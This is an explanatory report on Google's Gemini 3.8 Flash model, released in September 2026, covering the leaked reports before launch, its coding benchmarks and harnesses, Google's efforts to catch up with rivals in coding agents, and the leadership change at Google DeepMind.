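# Google's Coding-Focused AI Model of September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash

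## What was reported, and what did Google release?

Gemini 3.8 Flash is an AI model that Google released on 2 September 2026. It belongs to Gemini, a family of large models from Google's AI unit, Google DeepMind. Google builds these models into its search engine, chatbot and programming tools. They take a request, along with any attached documents or pictures, and write a reply, which may be an essay, a table or a working computer program. Gemini comes in several sizes. Pro is the large flagship line, and Flash models are smaller, faster and cheaper to run.

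News of the release came out a day early. Late on Tuesday 1 September, Gizmodo's *Right on Cue, Google Is Reportedly on the Verge of Shipping* reported that Google was about to release a "coding-first" model, four weeks after DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis had stepped aside as its chief executive. The article was based on a Wall Street Journal story, which cited unnamed people inside Google.

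### A report of a report

Mike Pearl, writing for Gizmodo, credited the news to "an anonymously-sourced story in the Wall Street Journal" and cited no informants of his own. Each claim therefore went from an insider to the Journal's reporters, who chose and worded what to print, and then to Pearl, who chose and worded it again. The Journal's reporters know who their informants are and can judge whether those people were in a position to know, but Pearl and his readers cannot.

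A reader that evening could probably infer that a new Flash model existed, that its release was close, and that some people near it thought well of its coding. How well it would serve anyone outside Google was much less certain, because employees have reasons to praise their own company's product and a flattering leak just before a launch can help the company.

Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) credited the Journal with the unflattering news that Google had discarded internal candidates for its delayed flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, because they improved too little on Flash. A press office planting a story would probably have left that out, which is a small reason to think that the Journal's sources were employees speaking without permission and that Google had not arranged the leak.

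*Gemini 3.8 Flash could land any day now* (Mehta, 2026) relayed the same Journal story for the site Android Authority about six hours after Gizmodo did. The two accounts agree on the name, the date and the better coding, but because both rely on one article, their agreement confirms only that the writers read it correctly. They differ on how the model compares with Claude Opus, a large model from the rival company Anthropic. Gizmodo wrote that Google's coders "like it better" than Opus, while Mehta wrote that Google's engineers found it better. These are different claims, since a programmer can like a tool because it answers quickly and still think another one does better work. A reader without the Journal's text cannot tell which claim the insiders made. Mehta also pointed out that the version of Opus was not specified.

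Business Insider reported the model's name and internal testing several days before the Journal's story, and on a different kind of evidence. 凤凰网's *AI竞赛白热化 谷歌新模型刚上线员工已开测下一版* (2026), a Chinese news report, relayed the Business Insider story on 28 August, Beijing time. Business Insider had obtained images showing a "Gemini 3.8 Flash" preview open to Google staff on Jetski, the company's internal coding tool. One employee trying it said it already felt clearly better than Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google had released earlier that month, but that it was too early for a full verdict. Some enthusiasts were also convinced they had spotted the model on Arena AI, a public site for comparing models where Google had tried out unreleased ones before.

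### Six claims and their outcomes

Gizmodo's relay of the Journal contains six claims about the model that a reader could hope to check.

| Claim | What followed | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The model's name is Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google released it under that name | Correct |
| Its code name is "Skimaki" | Google's model card and developer pages give no code name | Unconfirmed |
| It could come out as early as Wednesday 2 September | Google released it that day | Correct |
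| It has "significantly upgraded coding capabilities" | Google published higher coding scores than for 3.7 Flash, by uneven margins | Correct in direction, arguable in degree |
| Google staff tested it on Jetski | Business Insider had images of a preview there | Well supported, without Google's confirmation |
| Google's coders prefer it to Claude Opus | Google published nothing that would settle it | Outsiders cannot check it |

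The most impressive correct detail is the release date, although a new Flash model around September was easy to predict. Google had released Gemini 3.6 Flash in late July and 3.7 Flash three weeks later, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said on an earnings call that the company would try to keep up almost monthly releases, as 凤凰网 recalled. The exact day was harder to predict. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* (Doshi and Popa, 2026) went up at 11 a.m. New York time on the Wednesday, less than thirteen hours after Gizmodo's piece.

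The Journal's sources evidently knew the launch plan, which makes them more believable on other inside facts, such as the code name. "Skimaki" may well be right, and Google had no particular reason to publish it. Their knowledge of the plan lends much less support to the comparison with Opus. One well-placed person can know a launch date for certain, but a claim about what Google's coders like is someone's summary of many people's opinions.

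Developers usually measure coding ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so that they can compare different models. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* compares the new model with its predecessor on seven benchmarks. The score rose from 81.6 to 90.8 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests coding tasks with many steps, but only from 60.4 to 61.6 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, another software engineering test. The word "significantly" fits the first gain but hardly fits the second.

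Programmers now use AI models as coding agents, which work on a software task in many steps, reading files, running commands and correcting their own work. The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* notes that longer tasks, such as writing new software from scratch, require a model to read files and work out what the user wants. The model itself only produces text, so another piece of software, called the harness, opens files and runs tests on its behalf.

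The model and the harness work in a loop. A programmer types a request, such as finding out why a web page fails to load. The harness sends the model the request, instructions and a list of tools it may call. The model responds with a call, for instance to open a certain file. The harness carries out the call and returns the result, and the model produces its next call based on that result. This continues until the task is finished or the programmer steps in. According to Google Cloud's guide, every result must carry the same identifier and name as the call it answers, and the number of results must equal the number of calls. If the model is to leave notes on its progress between steps, the guide recommends giving it a separate tool for this, with fields for the previous step, the plan and the next step.

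SiliconANGLE's *Google launches two Gemini 3.8 models with cutting-edge reasoning capabilities* (2026) describes a harness as a collection of prompts, code files and other technical assets. A harness supplies the model's tools and instructions, so the same model can do well in one harness and badly in another. Google's staff tried and liked 3.8 Flash in Jetski, a harness that Google built for its own programmers and does not offer to customers. Customers use Antigravity, Google's public platform for building software with AI agents, or a harness of their own.

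The reported preference for 3.8 Flash over Claude Opus is the most newsworthy claim and the hardest to verify. Neither report of it gives the number of coders, the tasks they worked on, or whether they used both models in the same harness. The version of Opus also matters, because Google's published benchmark comparison included Claude Opus 5, and a preference over an older version would mean less. Doshi and Popa's announcement doesn't mention engineers preferring 3.8 Flash to a competitor's model. Google DeepMind did make a similar claim about a later model, Gemini 4 Argon, writing on its page that Argon was "quickly becoming the preferred model for engineers" on long software tasks, at Google and among its early partners. The lack of such a statement about 3.8 Flash doesn't show that the insiders were wrong, but their word is the only evidence.

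### The model that came out

Google released 3.8 Flash as a finished product. Google Cloud's specification page, *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, lists it as generally available, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Pro model in Google's own comparison, was still labelled "preview". 3.8 Flash accepts text, images, audio and video, but it produces only text, including program code. Google's developer page, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), lists tools that include running code, searching the web, searching files and operating a computer, the last of which is in preview.

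Models read and write in tokens, units of text that are often only part of a word, and Google charges by the token. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at one time. For 3.8 Flash it is 1,048,576, or about one million, and a single reply can run to 65,536. Google Cloud equates one million tokens with roughly 8.4 hours of audio. A large window is useful for a coding agent because the request, every file the harness opens and every result it sends back have to fit into the window together. The earlier Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.1 Pro have windows of the same size.

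Users can also set the reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before answering. Gemini 3.8 Flash offers low, medium (the default) and high. Higher effort uses more tokens because the model writes out more intermediate reasoning, which the customer also pays for. The independent developer Willison (2026), who asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, later recorded the effect on Gemini 4 Carbon, a more expensive model. For the same 40-token request, it produced 9,153 tokens at low effort, for about 9 cents, and 20,305 at high effort, for about 20 cents.

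Doshi and Popa explained the better results by saying that "3.8 Flash works harder," taking extra reasoning steps and calling its tools repeatedly on complex tasks. Google Cloud's guide tells developers to expect higher token consumption than with 3.7 Flash and, unusually for a guide to a new product, to consider staying with the older model if they mainly want to save computing power. This guidance shows that the improvement came at least partly from more work per task.

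*Gemini 3.8 Flash* (Google DeepMind, 2026), the model card, or standard fact sheet, that accompanies the release, presents the model as an update to 3.7 Flash and refers readers to the 3.7 card for the architecture, training data and hardware. The model's knowledge extends to March 2026 in some subjects but may stop at January 2025 in others. This matters less for an agent that can search the web, but a programmer who relies on the model's memory of a fast-changing software library could get outdated answers.

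Anyone could try Gemini 3.8 Flash on the first day. The model card lists six outlets: the Gemini chatbot app, Google AI Studio (where developers experiment with models), the API for outside software, a platform for large companies, Antigravity, and AI Mode (the part of Google Search that answers in full sentences). *Google Search AI Mode Using Gemini 3.8 Flash* (Schwartz, 2026) reported the model's arrival in Search within an hour of the announcement, citing a post by Robby Stein, the Google vice president in charge of the product. A sister model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, was available only to approved organisations that defend software against attack.

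In notes from that day, Willison reported that the model, asked to "make me a cool thing in html", built an interactive web page in 13 seconds for 1.8 cents. Willison then ran it in a coding agent with a very basic harness, where it extended an existing tool for displaying drawings to display whole web pages too. Willison called Flash "fast, cheap, and competent" at this kind of work. These jobs were too small to show much about how the model handles the long tasks on which Google's engineers had reportedly compared it with Opus, but they do independently confirm that it was a usable coding tool on the day it came out.

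### How far "coding-first" fits

The phrase comes from Gizmodo's headline. The body of the article doesn't attribute it to the Journal or to the insiders, who are quoted describing an upgrade to the model's coding but not how coding ranked among its purposes. The Journal's framing seems to have been more modest. The web address of its story, which Mehta links to, reads "new Google AI model said to narrow gap on coding ability". That wording implies that the model would still be behind, and a model can narrow a gap without putting coding first. Pearl's "coding-first" was part of a broader account in which Google DeepMind was finally about to "pivot to coding", as OpenAI had done in March.

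Gemini 3.8 Flash is a general-purpose model, despite the label "coding-focused". SiliconANGLE described it as general-purpose, and Google DeepMind's card gives the intended use as "general-purpose, production-ready agents", with software engineering as the first example and office work among the others. The model can take in 45 minutes of video, and Google put it into its search engine on the first day. Google's favourite word for it was "workhorse", and Doshi and Popa also promoted its results in finance, law and science. SiliconANGLE reported that, by Google's count, the model beat both Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on nine of sixteen benchmarks. The sixteen included tests of analysing financial data and reading charts.

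The label more accurately describes how Google advertised the model. Doshi and Popa called Gemini 3.8 the company's best reasoning and coding model yet. The page for outside developers lists "long-horizon software engineering" first among the model's purposes, ahead of autonomous agents and business workflows. In *才三周Flash就换代！谷歌上新两款Gemini 3.8*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 李 saw the core of the upgrade as a move from producing pieces of code to long software projects and autonomous agents. Nearly all of Google's demonstrations were programs the model had written: a playable 3D game made from a single prompt, a version of Google Maps for the old operating system DOS, and an interactive view of a disassembled piece of hardware.

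Even so, Google doesn't mention coding in its one-line summary of the release. It promises "next-generation intelligence for agentic workflows and cybersecurity". An agentic workflow is any job that an AI agent carries out in many steps. Android Authority had previewed the model that morning as an upgrade for coding, but after the release it followed Google in describing it as a model for agents and cybersecurity. A table in the developer's guide also lists "agentic workflows" as the model's first focus and coding as its second.

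The release is probably better described as agent-first than coding-focused, with coding as the most prominent use. An agent calls a tool, gets a result and continues, and the same loop can be used to write software, check a set of accounts or prepare a legal memo. A model that takes more steps and calls its tools more often should improve at all of these, and Google Cloud's figures are fairly consistent with that. Of the seven benchmarks in the guide, Terminal-Bench showed the largest gain over 3.7 Flash. The next largest was on a test of banking tasks, well ahead of the gains on the two other software engineering tests. The score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, fell slightly.

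Google was emphasizing coding before it released Gemini 3.8 Flash in September, the model that Gizmodo took as the sign of a turn to coding. When Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash in August, Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026) reported that the company was promoting it for better coding and knowledge work, and for putting more effort into planning and tool use. According to 凤凰网, Google had also described its Flash models as workhorses for coding and running agents before 3.8 Flash came out.

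## Why was Google thought to be behind in coding?

Google's emphasis on coding in the summer of 2026 was an attempt to catch up. When it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, the model appeared to outperform rival services on a range of benchmarks, and many observers thought Google was on the rise, according to The Star's *Google’s internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation. But *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, notes that new updates from Anthropic and OpenAI soon put Gemini back "in catch-up mode".

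Gemini 3 was as good in April as it had been in November, but by April coding agents had become the most lucrative use of new models. Google had no coding agent that programmers talked about the way they talked about its rivals' products.

### The market for coding agents

Chatbots that write code were already one of the industry's hottest markets in September 2025, the Associated Press reported (Fortune, 2025). Cat Wu, project manager of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, said in the article that the agent's users no longer looked at every line of code. By January 2026, hobbyists as well as engineers were using these tools. Axios' *Anthropic's "infinite vibe coding machine"* (2026) attributes the tools' appeal to letting people who had always relied on other people's software build their own websites, apps and data tools.

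A June commentary, 虎嗅网's *谷歌AI人才流失与Agent产品掉队* (2026), put Claude Code's annualised revenue above $2 billion and said OpenAI's competing agent, Codex, had four million weekly users two months after launch. The Decoder reported that OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, to free computing power for other models. "Coding is the single easiest way to actually make money," Keith Zhai, co-founder of the startup TinyFish, told Bloomberg. Zhai added that many Silicon Valley engineers switched between Claude Code and Codex to see which did better, and that Google often didn't come up.

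Google stood to lose training data as well as revenue. Raj Gajwani, a former Google executive, argued in the same investigation that the company that wins at coding this year gets the raw data to win at model capability next year. When programmers use an agent, its maker may learn which tasks they set, where the agent goes wrong and which of its changes they keep. Training on that data can improve the next model, which then attracts more programmers. The strength of this effect depends on how much of the data customers let the maker use, and Gajwani gave no measurement of it.

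Pichai gave a similar explanation. In May he said Google was "a bit behind" the frontier on agentic coding, tool use and long-horizon tasks, according to Search Engine Journal's *Pichai Says Google Is ‘A Bit Behind’ On Agentic Coding*. He attributed this partly to Google having too few products in front of developers, and therefore less coding data. He limited the admission to this kind of work and called Google's models very capable in text, voice and general reasoning. His admission is still the best single piece of evidence that the gap was real, because he spoke on the record and had a commercial reason to play the problem down, while most of the other testimony comes from unnamed or former employees.

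### One product against half a dozen

Anthropic and OpenAI each had one well-known coding agent. A programmer who wanted Anthropic's best model for a software project used Claude Code. According to 虎嗅网, by June Claude Code with the model Fable 5 could fix bugs unaided, rerun a program's tests until they all passed, and turn a design draft into production code.

Google spread Gemini's coding abilities over about six products, so a business that wanted to adopt AI coding had no obvious place to start. Bloomberg listed Gemini Code Assist, Gemini CLI, AI Studio, Firebase Studio and Jules, alongside Antigravity, which Google had launched in 2025 after paying $2.4 billion for talent and technology from the startup Windsurf. One insider told Bloomberg that DeepMind, Google Cloud, Google Core, Google Labs and the Android division were all pursuing AI coding in different ways.

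Kathy Korevec, who had run Jules, left for OpenAI in April and described the trouble in a public post as "Parallel tools. Overlapping surfaces." Korevec wrote that smart teams were solving similar problems in slightly different ways, and blamed the system rather than the talent. Korevec had just joined a competitor, but the list of products supports this description.

虎嗅网 went further and blamed the units' separate goals. It said DeepMind chased benchmark scores, Google Labs wanted attention on social media and Google Cloud wanted to sell access to the models, so nobody was responsible for whether a customer's job got done. The commentary is openly hostile to Google and caricatures each unit's motives, but it offers a plausible reason why a model can lead on benchmarks and still disappoint as an agent.

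Small differences in reliability compound over a long task. If a task takes *n* steps, the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one wrong step makes the whole task fail, then the chance of finishing is *pⁿ*. With 20 steps and 95 per cent reliability at each, the agent finishes only about 36 per cent of its tasks. At 98 per cent, it finishes about 67 per cent. A three-point difference that would hardly matter on a test of single questions therefore nearly doubles the number of completed tasks.

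Real agents do better than the formula predicts because they can notice a failed test and fix the mistake. Error recovery is therefore very valuable, as are sensible rules for asking permission and handing control back to a person. 虎嗅网 complained that Antigravity 2.0 still lacked a complete set of these mechanisms in June, and that Google had no mature pricing plan for corporate customers.

### Evidence from Google's own engineers

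Google barred most employees from using Claude Code or Codex, citing security, but they could request an exception if they had a business case. Three former employees told Bloomberg that some DeepMind teams used Claude Code, including teams working on the Gemini model itself. These engineers knew Google's own tools well and could have used them, so their choice of a competitor's tool is stronger evidence than a general complaint would be, though the former employees gave no figures for how many people used it. Google had also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which makes Claude Code.

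Limited computing power was another difficulty. A former employee said that engineers who tried the internal coding tools often ran into capacity limits because so many teams were competing for the same machines. The same person said that Google counted AI use in performance reviews, so an engineer could lose credit for not using a tool that was unavailable. Some engineers did not want to use the tools. Li's *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance* cites former employees who said that some engineers believed people should write all important code by hand to meet Google's standards.

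These accounts make it harder to judge the models from the behaviour of Google's staff. An engineer might have avoided Gemini because it wrote poor code, because the servers were full, or because they disliked machine-written code in general, and better training would help only with the first of these.

Google disputed the claim that it was slow to adopt AI. In April, a post on X called it "utterly mediocre" as an engineering organisation and argued that a long hiring freeze had kept out people who could have told its staff how far behind they were. Willison (2026) collected the replies. One, written on Google's behalf, said that more than 40,000 of its software engineers used agentic coding every week and listed the custom models and tools available to them. Another called the post "completely false". The 40,000 figure is good evidence that Google's engineers were using agents, but it doesn't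 show whether those agents were as good as Anthropic's, which is what worried DeepMind.

### The strike team and Brin's memo

By April, DeepMind had formed a group of researchers and engineers to improve Gemini's coding. Its leader was Sebastian Borgeaud, who had previously run Gemini's pre-training (the first and largest stage of training a model). Google co-founder Sergey Brin and DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, were directly involved. The technology news site The Information first reported on the group, citing three people who knew of the plans, and most other accounts, including heise's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models*, rely on that report. Bloomberg separately confirmed the group's existence through a former employee.

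The group concentrated on long tasks, in which small errors accumulate, including work on large existing codebases. Pichai later conceded, in May, that Google was weak at these tasks.

Brin wrote to DeepMind's staff that Google must "urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution" and turn its models into "primary developers" of code. The Verge's *Sergey Brin said Google needs to catch up to Anthropic* quotes the memo's order that every Gemini engineer "must be forced to use internal agents" for complex, multi-step tasks. Some engineers presumably used Jetski to comply, though the quoted order doesn't name it. Google separately tracked how much each team used Jetski and ranked the teams. Reuters reported that Brin made the same appeal in person at an April town hall, urging hundreds of employees to move faster while Anthropic was previewing its powerful Claude Mythos model. Brin also saw better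 coding as a step towards AI that improves itself.

Compulsory use could help because engineers who depend on a tool every day find its faults quickly, and their work with it produces some of the data that Google lacked from outside customers. But it could also lead people who have to climb a ranking to give an agent jobs that they would have done better themselves.

Google also relied more heavily on its private code. This code differs greatly from the public code that developers usually train coding models on, so a model trained on it should work better for Google's engineers. Google can't release such a model because it might reveal trade secrets. Customers would benefit only if its engineers used the model to build better public ones. TechRadar's *‘We must urgently bridge the gap’* therefore warned readers that they might not see the strike team's work, at least at first.

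Kavukcuoglu was meanwhile working with Google's main engineering group to bring the internal coding tools together under Antigravity. By May, Antigravity's use inside Google was "doubling every week", according to Pichai. He did not say how many users it had when the doubling began.

The effort did not go smoothly. John Jumper, a Nobel laureate at DeepMind who had also been working on AI coding, left in June. The Information reported that Google reorganised the strike team within months of creating it, turning the temporary group into a formal one. Google also widened the group's task to changing how it trained its models for coding and other office work, such as creating presentations. Anthropic and OpenAI were also extending their coding tools to office work. In July, ten current and former employees told Bloomberg they were frustrated at losing ground, according to Search Engine Journal's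 *Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro Over Coding Issues*. By then, weak coding had helped delay the flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro.

### How much code does AI write?

Reporters often illustrated the gap with the share of each company's code that AI writes. Google's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, put Google's share at about half on an earnings call in February 2026. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said early in the year that AI wrote nearly all of Anthropic's code. In April, Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026) compared the two figures, which make Google look far behind. By April, however, AI generated 75 per cent of Google's new code, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn, Li reported.

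Google's own researchers thought that Anthropic's tools were better, and its chief executive soon agreed in public that the company was behind. This suggests that the share, which made Google appear to be closing in on Anthropic that spring, was not a good measure of a model's quality.

The companies may not be counting the same thing. Google's 75 per cent covers code that AI generated and engineers approved. Cherny spoke of code created using AI, which could include work that a person directed closely. Neither figure separates code from an agent that builds a whole feature from code suggested by a tool that completes the line a programmer is typing.

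The share also gives every line the same weight. If an engineer writes 100 difficult lines by hand and has an agent add 300 lines of routine tests, AI has written 75 per cent of the code, although the engineer did the hard part. If the agent had used 600 lines for the same tests, the share would have been 86 per cent.

Company policy also affects the share of code written by AI. Google tracked the use of its tools, ranked teams by it and made some training compulsory, which would raise the share even if the models stayed the same. Its strict reviewers and crowded servers would lower it. Anthropic is much younger and has less old code to protect, so it can probably hand work to agents more freely. Some of Gemini's developers used Claude Code, so a small part of Google's AI-written code may have come from Anthropic's model.

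Heavy use of a tool does not imply that developers trust it. In a Stack Overflow survey of 49,000 people that heise cites, 84 per cent of developers used AI tools or planned to, yet 46 per cent distrusted the accuracy of the results. A better way to compare two models would be to give them the same tasks in the same harness and measure how many each completes, how long it takes and how much correction its code needs.

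### The Mechanize deal

On 5 August, Business Insider reported that Google was in talks with Mechanize, a San Francisco startup of about 35 people, over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, citing four people familiar with the talks. That was more than three times the $500 million valuation at which Mechanize had raised money in April, even though Google would not be buying the whole company. According to *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026), Google would hire some of the staff and take a non-exclusive licence to the technology. Mechanize would remain a separate company and could license the same technology to others.

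Mechanize makes training environments for coding agents. Each environment consists of an instruction, a working codebase and a grader, which is a program that checks whether the agent has done the job. The instruction might be to add a feature, deploy an application or find a bug in unfamiliar code. The grader scores the agent's work, and a developer can use that score to test a model or to train it by reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to act in the ways that earned high scores. Over many attempts, the model gets better at the whole task, including recovering from its own errors.

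GBA Eval, a test Mechanize introduced in May, gives an agent 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch. The emulator is a program that lets another computer run games made for Nintendo's old handheld console. Mechanize argued that existing public tests sometimes overestimate and sometimes underestimate how well models can program, 凤凰网 reported. Mechanize sells tests, so it had an interest in that conclusion.

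Pichai had blamed Google's shortage of coding data on its lack of a popular developer product. Training environments appeal to Google because they provide practice material without such a product. They are an imperfect substitute, because a grader rewards only what its author thought to check and can miss confusing or hard-to-maintain code that a paying customer would notice.

On 12 September, IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) relayed a Business Insider report that Google had completed the Mechanize deal. Mechanize's co-founder and former chief executive, Tamay Besiroglu, had joined DeepMind in August, according to his LinkedIn profile, and more than ten of the company's engineers reportedly moved too. Mechanize was to continue under a new chief executive. The $1.5 billion figure was reportedly under discussion in August, and the final price may have been different.

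Google had used a similar arrangement with Windsurf, whose former chief executive, Varun Mohan, later ran Antigravity. Such arrangements bring in people and technology without the antitrust review that a full takeover could face. Most of the recruits from Mechanize went to work on mid-training, a stage between a model's broad initial training and its final tuning. They arrived too late to influence Gemini 3.8 Flash much, which Google released on 2 September.

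### Google's answer

Google did not accept that coding agents were the right measure of its overall position. When Bloomberg asked in July about the delayed flagship, the company replied that it was "shipping quickly across a wide range of models" and keeping them "highly cost-effective for customers". In April, it had told reporters that large numbers of employees were adopting its internal coding tools and that this was "turbocharging" the development of its models.

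The argument about cost has some merit for agents in particular. An agent calls its model repeatedly, so a cheap model that is slightly less reliable can be the better purchase for routine work. The argument is weaker for long, difficult projects, where a failed attempt wastes both money and an engineer's time.

Google also had far greater reach than Anthropic. Chrome, Android and its other large products have billions of users, and in May it made Gemini 3.5 Flash the default model in Search's AI Mode worldwide. Google designs its own AI chips and had the money to keep spending. On 1 June, at the height of the complaints about Google's coding tools, Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company that Warren Buffett built, put another $10 billion into Google's parent, Alphabet.

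Companies were still working out how to use AI, and Bloomberg noted that Google's wide range of tools also gave it more chances to find one that caught on. In Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, an interview recorded just after Google's developer conference in May, Kilpatrick suggested that the company had seen the shift to agents coming. Google was already talking about agents at the time of Gemini 2.0, which he thought was "a little bit early", and the idea was only becoming real with Gemini 3.5.

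Of these advantages, reach probably helped least with coding. Search queries contain no record of how to repair a large program, so Google could have billions of Search users and still lack the data that Pichai said it needed.

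## Did the change of leadership at Google DeepMind bring the turn to coding?

On 5 August 2026, while Google was trying to catch up in coding, it announced that Demis Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, the lab he had co-founded in London in 2010. He became the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, who had been involved in the coding team since April, took over daily operations.

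Google made Kavukcuoglu senior vice president of the lab, reporting to Pichai, but did not make him chief executive (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). His new responsibilities included Gemini model development, frontier AI research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and developer products.

Four weeks later, Gizmodo presented the coming release of Gemini 3.8 Flash as a result of the leadership change. Its subheadline read "Looks like it's time to pivot to coding," and Pearl wrote that the timing was "no accident".

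### The reasons they gave

In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Google published the messages that Pichai and Hassabis had sent to staff. Pichai wrote that Google had to "accelerate all this work" and stay focused on the frontier of AI. He wrote that it also wanted to shape artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. The two had long discussed a role in which Hassabis could give AGI his full attention, and Hassabis was already spending much of his time on engagements outside the company.

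Hassabis told staff that he felt AGI was "close at hand" and that he wanted time to think about the big picture. He also planned to do more at Isomorphic, because he considered human health the most important use of AI. He added that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders, "as they have been for a while".

Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* quotes a third message, in which Kavukcuoglu said that his main concern was delivering the planned Gemini models and that the lab had to work with "absolute intention and velocity".

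Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned coding. Pichai came closest when he wrote that Google was "super focused on the areas where we need to improve". Executives rarely discuss their disagreements in messages like these, so we can infer little from the omission.

Two people who knew Hassabis gave a more personal reason in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026). They said that nobody had pushed him out, and that he had struggled to find satisfaction as a technology executive rather than a scientist. But an engineer said in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) that colleagues wondered whether Hassabis would eventually leave the chairman's role and the company altogether.

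### Departures, morale and the share price

Jeff Dean, the lab's chief scientist, left on the same day after 27 years at Google. With Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, he founded Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to speed up discoveries in machine learning, science and engineering. Google is a founding investor and supplies its computing power. Dean told the New York Times that the new company might make decisions that were not in its purest financial interest, which is harder at a listed company. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), a Google spokesperson said that Dean's exit and Hassabis's move were unconnected.

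Dean and Vinyals had led Gemini's development with Noam Shazeer, who had gone to OpenAI in June, Cyprus Mail reported. Gemini therefore lost all three technical co-leads within about two months. Meanwhile, John Jumper, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel had joined Anthropic. The three had worked together on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

The four current and former employees Nolan interviewed blamed the departures on rivals' offers of a great deal of money, frustration at being behind, and some employees' wish to get shares in other labs before those labs went public. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said that people were burning out. Company sources also told Axios that low morale had contributed to the delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro. Some of the discontent had nothing to do with coding. More than 580 employees had signed a letter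 against an April deal that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, and several people resigned over the deal.

Alphabet's shares fell 4 per cent on the day by most accounts, and about 5 per cent according to Nolan, whose report appeared before the market closed. Investors heard about Hassabis and Dean at the same time, so we can't tell from the fall which of the two they were worried about losing.

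### The case for "no accident"

Pearl's argument rests on the differences between Hassabis and Brin and on the timing of the release. Hassabis, a Nobel laureate, seems more comfortable with science and had sounded "as recently as last year" as if he was in no hurry to release revolutionary models, given the risks. Brin was reportedly planning to ship competitive Gemini models quickly. A model built for coding arrived within a month of Hassabis stepping aside.

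There is better evidence for Hassabis's caution than Pearl gave. He did warn in February 2025 that an AI race makes the technology harder to keep safe, in an interview for Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). But he kept giving such warnings until shortly before he stepped aside. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* quotes him at Davos in January 2026 wishing for "a slightly slower pace". In June he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top labs, in an interview published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). According to Semafor, about three weeks before the reshuffle he proposed that the United States set up a standards body for AI. Labs would share new models with it 30 days before launch and could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks.

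That proposal fits badly with Google's summer schedule. Google released 3.8 Flash on 2 September, only 20 days after 3.7 Flash. Under a 30-day rule, it would have had to hand over 3.8 Flash on 3 August, ten days before it launched 3.7 Flash.

Others had also noticed a conflict over research priorities. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, wrote the day after the announcement that Google had to catch up in coding to compete, but that Hassabis thought other directions mattered more in the long run. He gave the example of world models, which learn to simulate how an environment behaves. The Financial Times, as quoted by SmarterX, wrote that control of Google's AI was moving from London to Silicon Valley as "commercial urgency eclipses the research-led culture". Google denied that power was shifting.

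Cai (2026) interviewed seven people who knew about Gemini's development for the Reuters investigation *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*. One of them said that Kavukcuoglu had Brin's backing. Cai also cited an earlier Reuters report that Hassabis had worked against some projects that could have earned Alphabet money, although his allies at Google rejected the idea that he neglected the business.

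Pearl's account is plausible because the man who wanted to slow the race was gone, the founder who wanted it to go faster had got the manager he preferred, and Google's next models were marketed for their coding ability.

### Caution and competition

But Hassabis's public caution was mostly about the whole industry. When an interviewer at Davos asked whether he would support a pause if every other big AI company agreed to join, he answered "I think so" (New Savanna, *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). His standards body would also have applied to his competitors. Someone can want all the labs to slow down and still see no point in slowing down alone, since the others would pull ahead.

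Hassabis seems to have competed in earnest. Fortune (2026) recalled in April that his response to ChatGPT's arrival was "This is war". In a February interview, Fortune (2026) reported that Google had restructured its AI work to bring back the "shipping culture" of 10 to 15 years earlier, and Hassabis spoke well of the results. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* describes him as a researcher in the most commercially urgent phase of his career.

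Gemini 3.5 Pro, the most conspicuous delay of Hassabis's last months in charge, was late at least partly because it was weak at coding. If his worries about risk had been slowing Google down, one would expect somebody to describe a finished model that he had stopped. Cai, Albergotti and Nolan all spoke to insiders, some quite critical of him, and none reported such a case.

### Who was running Gemini before August?

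The handover changed less than the job titles suggest. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) reported in June 2025 that Google had made Kavukcuoglu chief AI architect, a new post, and a senior vice president reporting directly to Pichai. He therefore kept the same rank and boss in August 2026.

Five of Cai's sources said Kavukcuoglu had been overseeing model development for more than a year by then. Two said Hassabis had handed management of Gemini to his deputies soon after starting the project in 2023. The Information said the news "doesn't mean much" because Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day.

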